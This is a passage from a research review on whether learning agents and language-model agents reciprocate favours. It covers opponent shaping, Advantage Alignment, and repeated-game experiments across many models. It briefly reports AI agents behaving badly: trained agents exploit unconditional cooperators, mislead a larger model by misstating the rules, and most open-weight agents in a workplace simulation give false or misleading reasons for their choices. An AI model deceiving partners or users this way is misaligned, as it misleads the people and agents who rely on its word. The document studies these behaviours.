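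### The baseline decides what counts as kind

All of these measures compare the partner's action with a counterfactual baseline, an action it might have taken instead. The choice of baseline largely determines whether an agent credits its partner for help that required no sacrifice or for refraining from harm.

Suppose a partner can help an agent by 5 units without losing anything itself. In a separate decision, the partner can gain 1 unit by taking 5 from the agent. The table applies each formula to these two choices and ignores any later effects. Positive numbers count in the partner's favour and negative numbers against it. In the last two rows, "well" means the partner helps or refrains from taking nine times in ten, and "badly" means it does so one time in ten.

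| Method | Baseline | Gives free help | Refuses free help | Refrains from harm | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerer and Peysakhovich | Jointly trained cooperative policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Morri and colleagues | Agent's own cooperative policy | 0 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Eccles and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Partner's usual conduct, if it usually behaves well | +0.5 | −4.5 | +0.5 | −4.5 |
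| Eccles and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Partner's usual conduct, if it usually behaves badly | +4.5 | −0.5 | +4.5 | −0.5 |

With a cooperative baseline, the agent expects good conduct, so helping and refraining from harm both score zero. The agent can punish but has no extra reward for a generous partner. The two switching methods treat refusals to help differently. Lerer and Peysakhovich's agent ignores a refusal if helping would not have lowered the partner's payoff, because the partner gained nothing by refusing. If helping would have lowered that payoff by 2 units, the refusal would have a debit of 2. Dufwenberg and Kirchsteiger's model ranks these refusals the opposite way, treating a refusal as more unkind when helping required no sacrifice. Lerer and Peysakhovich's rule makes sense as deterrence, since a selfish partner has no reason to refuse help that requires no sacrifice,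 but it leaves spite unpunished. Morri and colleagues' agent counts the refusal as a loss of 5 units, however much the partner would have sacrificed by helping.

When the baseline is the partner's usual conduct, the score depends on the partner's habits, but here too it doesn't depend on how much the partner gives up. A partner that usually causes harm earns a lot of credit for stopping once, while a reliable partner earns almost none for a hundredth favour. If the estimates are accurate, any policy's average score against its own baseline is zero, so a partner that always helps gets the same score as one that had no choice. Axiom S allows this tie, but it leaves the agent with no reason to repay its most dependable helper. If a Reciprocator gives its extra reward a weight of 1, giving up 1 unit to bring its partner 2 is worthwhile only when its balance is at least 1/2. From a starting balance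 of zero, one favour worth 5 units reaches that level only if the partner helps no more than nine times in ten.

Both methods with this baseline show signs of the effect. Eccles and colleagues examined 100 episodes of Coins and found that taking the other player's coin had an average niceness of −0.35, compared with −0.004 for collecting one's own coin and 0.007 for actions that picked up no coin. The innovator had mostly learned to leave the imitator's coins alone, so it received almost no niceness credit for doing so.

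In the prisoner's dilemma, Zhou and colleagues found that a Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell in cycles. They explain that once the selfish learner cooperates predictably, its measured influence shrinks towards zero. The Reciprocator then pursues its ordinary reward and starts to exploit the learner, before cooperation resumes. They update the baseline slowly, using several past episodes, because a partner could easily manipulate a baseline that adjusted immediately. Steady help also comes to count for less under Pant and Yu's moving average.

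A designer can avoid this by fixing the baseline in advance. Eccles and colleagues also tested imitators that used hand-written measures of niceness. In Cleanup, each piece of waste removed counted as +1, however often the innovator cleaned, so regular help kept its value. In Coins, taking the wrong coin counted as −1 and everything else as zero. Because the researchers chose a different baseline for each game, only the Cleanup measure gave credit for helping.

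### Shaping how a partner learns

An agent can also learn to reciprocate without any reward for doing so. Ordinary learning algorithms treat the partner as a fixed part of the environment. In opponent shaping, an agent instead accounts for its partner's learning and acts partly to influence it. An early method, LOLA (2018), calculates how the agent's policy will affect the partner's next learning update. Agents using LOLA learned tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma while pursuing only their own reward.

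Shaping doesn't always lead to cooperation. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a shaping method called MFOS scored −0.65 against a selfish learner, which scored only −1.88. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) reports that language model agents can also influence each other's learning, with some shapers trying to exploit their partners and others encouraging cooperation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to reputation. Its agent calculates how an act will change the agent's reputation among third parties and how that will affect its later rewards.

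Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models with a shaping method called Advantage Alignment. Standard reinforcement learning made models from several families greedy in all three of their games, even when the models had started out more cooperative. Advantage Alignment changes how strongly training reinforces each action. In place of the agent's own advantage at step t, A₁(t), it uses

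A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × S(t),

where A₂(t) is the partner's advantage, S(t) is the sum of the agent's own earlier advantages with more weight on recent ones, β sets the strength of the effect and γ discounts the future. Take an action that costs the agent 1 unit and brings its partner 2, like returning the favour, and let β and γ be 1. If things have recently gone well for the agent and S is 1, the total is −1 + 2 = 1, so training makes the action more likely. If S is −1, the total is −3 and training makes it less likely.

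The added term looks much like the Reciprocator's extra reward, since both multiply past benefit by present help, but S doesn't separate what the partner did from the agent's own good play. The reason for the term also differs, because it comes from calculating how to raise the agent's own reward when the partner tends to choose whatever gives the partner the most reward. Returning favours makes them more rewarding for the partner to give. The formula applies in the last round too, because returning a favour there can make earlier favours worthwhile. An agent trained in this way might therefore return a favour on the final day of a contract even though its training aimed only at its own reward, so final-round behaviour is a poor test of whether a trained agent has a reciprocal preference.

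How the agent treats unconditional cooperators is more revealing. In one game, two players repeatedly divide items they may value differently. The table shows average payoffs for agents built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model from 2024.

| Pairing | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 109.8 | 109.8 |
| Defector with defector | 82.5 | 82.5 |
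| Advantage Alignment with defector | 82.0 | 86.5 |
| Unconditional cooperator with defector | 68.3 | 141.7 |
| Advantage Alignment with unconditional cooperator | 134.0 | 102.7 |

The trained agents cooperated with each other and lost little to defectors, but they exploited partners that always cooperated. A shaping agent has no reason to repay a partner whose behaviour won't change, whereas an agent with a reciprocal preference would repay it. Some of this exploitation probably comes from failed training, because 2 of the 8 runs ended in greedy play. Even if those two runs behaved exactly like defectors, the other six would still have averaged about 131 to the cooperators' 114.

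Piche and colleagues also trained new selfish agents against fixed opponents in a game with private information and messages. The new agents learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model, partly by misstating the rules to it, but they learned to cooperate with the Advantage Alignment agents.

The method needs both agents' rewards during training, which companies with competing interests may not want to share, but the trained agent can play without them. Its settings may also need adjusting for each model. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to a model from another family, Olmo 3 7B, all three training runs broke down and the model began producing malformed output.

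## Whether language model agents reciprocate

Piche and colleagues trained language models to cooperate with partners that cooperate back, but most language model agents have had no such training. Developers train a large language model first to predict text, then to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. They do not program in a weight on another agent's payoff or a rule such as tit-for-tat. Any reciprocity the model shows is a by-product of its training, and researchers have to infer it from the model's choices.

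### How researchers measure it

The most common method is to have a language model play a repeated game in text. The experimenter gives the model the rules and the history so far in a prompt, the model replies with its next move, and the experimenter adds the result to the next prompt. The partner can be another language model or a fixed strategy such as tit-for-tat. The experimenter then compares how often the model cooperates after its partner cooperated with how often it cooperates after its partner defected.

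A large gap between how often an agent cooperates after its partner cooperates and how often it does so after its partner defects doesn't prove reciprocity. An agent that ignores its partner could always cooperate in half its games and always defect in the other half. If each game is ten rounds against tit-for-tat, all nine of the agent's moves after the first follow cooperation in the cooperative games. In the other games, its second move follows cooperation and the remaining eight follow defection. The agent therefore cooperates 90 percent of the time after cooperation and never after defection, but only because its partner is copying it. Experimenters can avoid this problem by choosing the history of moves themselves.

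In trust games, researchers measure reciprocity by how much more the second mover returns when it has received more. A preference for equal payoffs can produce the same pattern, as in Cox's experiments with people, so the test needs a control in which no player chose the transfer.

A third method is to fit a utility function to choices. In the favour game, returning changes B's utility by 2w − 1, where w is the weight on A's payoff. A common assumption is that B returns with probability

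1/(1 + e^(−β(2w − 1))),

where β measures how consistently B picks the better option. Suppose β is 5, and w is 0.6 after a chosen favour and 0.2 after a software fault. B then returns 73 percent of chosen favours and 5 percent of windfalls. A researcher who fits a single w to equal numbers of both will get about 0.45, a weight that B never has. The fitted function hides the reciprocity because it has no term for A's conduct.

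Language models have also been trained on text about these games. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found in *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, that recent language models often referred to known economic results in their written reasoning. A language model that recognises a repeated prisoner's dilemma may cooperate conditionally because textbooks recommend it, but may behave quite differently in a negotiation with the same incentives.

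### Pairs that compromised without reciprocating

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared 764 people with 800 agents, all running on Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, in a task where players choose one of nine locations. Higher locations offer larger rewards but carry a greater risk of attack by a predator, which deducts a fixed amount. Each player first chooses alone, then plays 60 rounds with a partner, in which the pair is placed at the midpoint of their two choices and shares the result equally. Prompts made some agents cautious, some neutral and some bold.

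Like people, the agents moved towards their partners. The more cautious agent in each pair moved about 0.67 of a step on average, and the bolder one moved 0.36. Among people, the bolder partner moved more, by 0.54 of a step compared with 0.34 for the more cautious partner.

Okada and colleagues tested for reciprocity by measuring how each player's next move depended on the partner's last one, controlling for the distance between the two players. If the partner steps towards a player and the player steps towards the partner in return, the two move in opposite directions along the scale, so reciprocity gives a negative coefficient. The coefficient was −0.147 for people (standard error 0.023) and −0.016 for the agents (standard error 0.010, p = 0.104). The agent estimate, based on 44,800 decisions, is precise enough to exclude an effect as large as the human one.

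This coefficient can reflect more than reciprocity. Suppose two players are at 3 and 7, and the player at 3 wants the midpoint to stay at 5. If the partner moves to 6, the first player must move to 4 to keep it there. The player is only maintaining its preferred level of risk, but the move looks like a returned concession. Some of the human effect may come from such adjustments. The result for the agents is easier to interpret because they hardly responded to their partner's last step for any reason.

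Okada and colleagues tested only one language model, and they acknowledge that the assigned personalities may have made its behaviour more rigid. The two partners also shared every gain and loss equally, so a step towards the other was less clearly a favour than giving up time on a cluster.

### Conditional cooperation in 25 language models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026) compared 25 language models from seven developers in 38 games, including prisoner's dilemmas, public goods games and trust games. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the cooperation games, depending on their partner's previous move.

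| Language model | After the partner cooperated | After the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |

Most of these language models responded strongly to what their partner did. The two small GPT-5 models defected almost regardless, and Llama 3.3 cooperated slightly more with partners that had just defected. The size of the effect of a partner's last move on cooperation is uncertain, because some partners copied the other player, which can make the effect look larger. Affonso also ran only one trial for each combination of game and opponent with the newest models.

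The prompts stated the number of rounds, so behaviour in the final round helps to separate strategic reciprocity from other motives. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54 percent of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth, so it evidently cooperated for the sake of later rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9 percent of the time in the last round.

Affonso suggests that cooperation may be an end in itself for the Claude models, but accepts that they may not reason backwards from the last round. The figures in the table point to a simpler explanation, that Opus 4.6 may just have applied its usual rule to the last round. If it cooperated at the same conditional rates in round ten as in any other round, it would cooperate 57 percent of the time when about 60 percent of its partners had cooperated in round nine. An agent with a reciprocal preference would also apply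 its usual rule in the last round, and so would a program running tit-for-tat.

In the trust games, Affonso's trust index ranges from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. These games provide limited evidence about reciprocity because the main text doesn't report how the amount returned rose with the amount sent.

These results may not hold for the next version of a language model. Overall cooperation fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. A company that upgrades its scheduling program could unintentionally stop it from returning favours.

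### The same histories put to five language models

Pal, Mallela and colleagues avoided the copying problem in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (January 2026). They told each language model what had happened in the previous round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible history. They called the options L and R and didn't name the game. Two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. The table shows how many times out of 50 each language model cooperated.

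| Language model | Both had cooperated | Only the language model had | Only the partner had | Neither had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 |

To isolate the effect of the partner's conduct, we have to compare histories in which the language model made the same move. When it had cooperated, all five models were much more cooperative towards a partner that had also cooperated than towards one that had defected. When it had defected, only Llama 3.3 showed this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated and GPT-4o defected whatever the partner had done. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated than with one that had defected. Their behaviour was closer to win-stay, lose-shift, a well-known rule that repeats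 a move after a high score and changes it after a low one. This rule can sustain cooperation, but it isn't reciprocal, because defecting against a cooperator scores 5 points and so leads it to defect again.

Llama 3.3 looks reciprocal here, mildly anti-reciprocal in Affonso's games and unresponsive in Okada and colleagues' task. The studies differed in many ways. For example, Pal and colleagues required a single-letter answer with no explanation and used settings that make answers nearly deterministic, while Affonso's allowed more random variation. A measured tendency to reciprocate therefore applies to a language model in a particular setup.

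Even the length of the history affects cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 always cooperated when told only that it had just exploited a cooperative partner, but never cooperated when also told that both had cooperated in the round before that.

### Cooperation in the last round

Pal and colleagues also ran a one-shot version, telling the two agents in the prompt that they would not interact again. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o never cooperated in 50 trials. Yet in games of exactly ten rounds, both cooperated in every round, including the last. Only GPT-5 defected in round ten, after cooperating in the first nine.

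A reciprocal preference fits the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, which cooperated in the last of ten rounds but not in the one-shot game, because nine rounds of good treatment would have raised the weight on the partner's payoff. A selfish agent has no reason to cooperate in the last round, and an agent with a fixed concern for its partner should have shown some cooperation in the one-shot game. However, the prompt for round ten also listed nine identical rounds of mutual cooperation, and a system trained to predict text may have continued the pattern. An experimenter could test this by telling the language model that a random draw had chosen all of its partner's moves. A reciprocal agent should then cooperate less, while one that continues patterns should cooperate as before.

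Claude Sonnet 4's usual rule is also a poor strategy for a selfish agent. The model defects once after its partner exploits it and then cooperates again, even if the partner has defected twice. A partner that always defects therefore scores 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on in successive rounds. When Pal and colleagues told the model that each round had a 50 percent chance of being the last, it kept to the same rule. A partner that always defected could then expect about 7.3 points from the game, compared with 6 for one that always cooperated.

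### When helping costs nothing

Another experiment by Pal and colleagues closely resembles the favour game with free help. Cooperating gave the partner 10 points and took x points from the language model, and the researchers varied x from 0 to 10. At x = 0, an agent's move has no effect on its own payoff in that round.

All five language models gave free help after a round in which both players had helped, and after one in which neither had. When only the language model had helped, Llama 3.3 helped again in all 50 trials, but Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o did so in none, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2 and GPT-5 in 4. These four therefore nearly always withheld 10 points from a partner that had refused them free help, although they gained nothing from it in that round.

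An agent with a reciprocal preference would do this, but the prompt mentioned further rounds, so the refusals could also be meant to influence the partner. Some of the other answers don't look like gratitude or resentment. When help was free, GPT-4o always helped if both agents had just refused, but never if it had just refused and its partner had helped.

The experiment also can't show whether language models value help more when the giver gives up more to provide it. Both players face the same x, so when the partner gives up more to help, the model must also give up more to help in return. After defecting against a partner that helped, GPT-5 helped next time in 50 of 50 trials at x = 0, 16 at x = 5 and 1 at x = 10. This decline could be due to the equal rise in what GPT-5 itself had to give up.

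### Prompt wording and reasoning

Adding one sentence to the prompt could change most of these results. The standard prompt already defined the final reward as the total number of points. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points", Claude Sonnet 4 defected after every history. When they added "Be a saint" instead, four of the five models cooperated after every history, including one in which the partner had exploited them. Without such a sentence, a model's choices depend partly on what kind of task it infers it has been set.

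Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that language models that reason at length before answering cooperate less. They counted how many times out of 100 each model cooperated in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

| Standard version | Cooperated | Reasoning version | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95 | o1 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 3 |
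| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | With extended thinking | 96 |

GPT-4o cooperated in 95 percent of these trials but in none of Pal and colleagues' one-shot trials. The two teams described the game differently, which probably explains more of the gap than any stable trait of GPT-4o.

One-shot games of this kind measure cooperation, not reciprocity, because the partner hasn't done anything yet. Li and Shirado's ten-round public goods game, played in groups of four, is more relevant. GPT-4o cooperated less over time when it played alongside o1, and o1 cooperated more when it played alongside GPT-4o. Both models seem to have adjusted to how the others played, even though o1, the reasoning model, was less cooperative.

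The effect of reasoning may also be smaller in later language models. In Affonso's data, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5 percent of the time without extended reasoning and 26.5 percent with it. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rates with and without it differed by less than a percentage point.

Results for GPT-4 and other early language models are now mainly of historical interest. Pal and colleagues describe experiments by Elif Akata and others in which GPT-4 began by cooperating but never cooperated again after the other player defected once. It resumed cooperating if the prompt said that the other player could make mistakes. Mentioning even a small chance that the game would end made GPT-4 defect in every round, whereas GPT-4o kept cooperating under similar conditions. In work by Nicolò Fontana and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 failed to retaliate even when their opponents cooperated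 less than 30 percent of the time.

### Favours between agents at work

In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) observed agents in a setting with no stated payoffs. In a simulated company, employees' personal agents divide up tasks on their behalf. The agents of two employees, Alice and Carol, learn from private messages that each woman wants to avoid working with a colleague who has harassed her. One of the women has to take the task that involves him, so the two agents compete for the other task.

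Of the 180 agents in this position, 31 offered the other agent a favour, such as reviewing work or taking over part of a project. Claude Opus 5 did so in 11 of 20 cases and Qwen3.8-flash in 9 of 20, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Few of the offers depended on the other agent taking the unwanted task, and Claude Opus 5 mostly promised support whatever the outcome. The other agent cited an offer among its reasons for giving way in only one run.

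This result is weak evidence against reciprocity, because the offers were promises rather than favours already done, and giving way would have placed the agent's own user with someone who had harassed her. Few people would agree to that in exchange for a document review. The result does suggest that offering favours isn't an effective way for these agents to settle a serious conflict.

The offers also raise the question of who bears the burden of a favour, which the favour game leaves out. The agents were offering the time of employees who hadn't agreed to do the work. An agent that receives such an offer would need to decide whether to credit the offering agent for the employee's sacrifice, and whether the promise is likely to be kept.

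Asking agents for their reasons won't settle whether they reciprocate. Of the 135 open-weight agents that tried to keep their user away from the colleague, 107 gave false or misleading reasons for wanting the other task. In Okada and colleagues' experiment, the agents' statements about who was responsible for a result revealed little about how far each agent would compromise.

### Putting a chosen preference into a language model

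A developer who wants a particular kind of reciprocity can try to steer an existing language model or train it further. Cook and colleagues first estimated the preferences their language models already had. In dictator games, most models split a sum almost equally with a passive recipient. When the researchers fitted the Fehr–Schmidt model to these choices, they estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than experiments usually find in people.

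They then tried to change the preferences by disguising the task (for example, by presenting the division of money as a currency exchange), assigning the language model a persona, or using control vectors. A control vector pushes the numbers a model computes internally in a direction associated with a concept. Disguising the task and using control vectors reliably made choices more selfish, while personas had less effect.

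The recipient in a dictator game has done nothing for the dictator to reward or punish, so these estimates describe only a fixed concern for others. A control vector that makes a language model more generous would probably do so whether the model had been treated well or badly. To make the model reciprocate, a developer could set the vector's strength according to the partner's record, but the reciprocity would then come from the program that reads the record, not from the model. The developer could instead look for a vector that widens the gap between how the model responds to help its partner chose to give and help its partner was forced to give.

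In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) instead solved simple games for the best choices under a given utility function and trained GPT-4o on those choices. They used one utility function for *Homo economicus*, which cares only about its own payoff, and another for *Homo moralis*, which also cares about what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Small sets of examples were enough to move GPT-4o towards each type, and the training also affected its choices in a pricing simulation.

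Neither utility function contains a weight that depends on the partner's conduct, but *homo moralis* can still look reciprocal. In its simplest form, its utility is

(1 − κ) × its payoff against the partner's expected strategy + κ × its payoff if the partner used its own strategy.

An agent can cooperate conditionally even though its κ never changes, as in a sequential prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as Pal and colleagues' game, where each agent is equally likely to move first. If κ is above 2/3 and the agent expects its partner to follow the same strategy, its best plan is to cooperate when it moves first, return cooperation and punish defection. If everyone followed this plan, nobody would defect first, so the response to a defection doesn't affect the moral part of the agent's utility, and the agent chooses that response out of self-interest. The agent would also cooperate if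 chance had made the cooperative first move, whereas an agent with a reciprocal preference might not.

To train a preference that depends on conduct, a developer would replace the fixed weight with one that varies with the history. The training examples would then have to offer the same options after different histories and give different correct answers. The reciprocal version of B described earlier had a willingness to pay of 0.6 after A chose to help, 0.55 after A left a good arrangement in place and 0.2 after a software fault. Its training examples could look like this:

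| Units B gives up to bring A 2 | A chose to help | A left the arrangement in place | Software fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Return | Return | Return |
| 1 | Return | Return | Keep |
| 1.15 | Return | Keep | Keep |
| 1.3 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The developer would have to vary the price, because a language model couldn't learn any difference between the first two histories if every example had a price of 1. The developer would also have to choose the three weights, because Axioms R and S determine only their order. A language model could learn to associate the word "fault" with Keep, so the developer should check its choices in games with different payoffs and descriptions.

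### A test of the status quo and the giver's cost

None of the experiments above changes the status quo while leaving the responder's options the same, so they don't test Axiom S. Cox and colleagues' give and take games could test it with a language model playing B. In either game, a generous choice by A leaves both players with $10, and B can then pay to raise A's payoff by $2.

An experimenter could vary the price of this reward from a few cents to $2, rather than fixing it at $1, and measure the language model's willingness to pay directly by recording where it stops paying. Axiom S implies that this amount should be at least as high after A gives as after A declines to take. In a third version, a random draw would decide whether the money moves, and willingness to pay should then be no higher than after either choice by A. The experiments with people lacked this control. The experimenter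 should also state in the prompt that the agents will never meet again, to remove any strategic reason for rewarding A.

Some parts of the test are easier to run with language models than with people. An experimenter can use the same neutral verb in every version, so that the words "give" and "take" don't affect the result. The experimenter can also specify separately who starts with the money and what happens if A sends no command. This would show which definition of the status quo, if any, a language model's choices follow.

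Running the same prompt many times adds little evidence when the settings make answers nearly deterministic. Many counts in Pal and colleagues' experiments were exactly 0 or 50. The experimenter should vary the amounts, names and descriptions, and treat each version as one observation. Unfamiliar amounts would also make it harder for the language model to recognise a published experiment.

Testing the effect of the giver's cost requires a different comparison, similar to the lost wallet game. After A helps, B would always choose between (10, 15) and (12, 14), with A's payoff first. Only the result of holding would change:

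| If A holds (A, B) | What helping costs A before any repayment |
|---|---|
| (12, 10) | 2 |
| (10, 10) | 0 |
| (8, 10) | −2 |

B's options and its gain from being helped are the same in every row. Only what A would have received by holding changes. If a language model playing B gives up more to return the favour in the first row than in the others, A's sacrifice must be affecting its choice.
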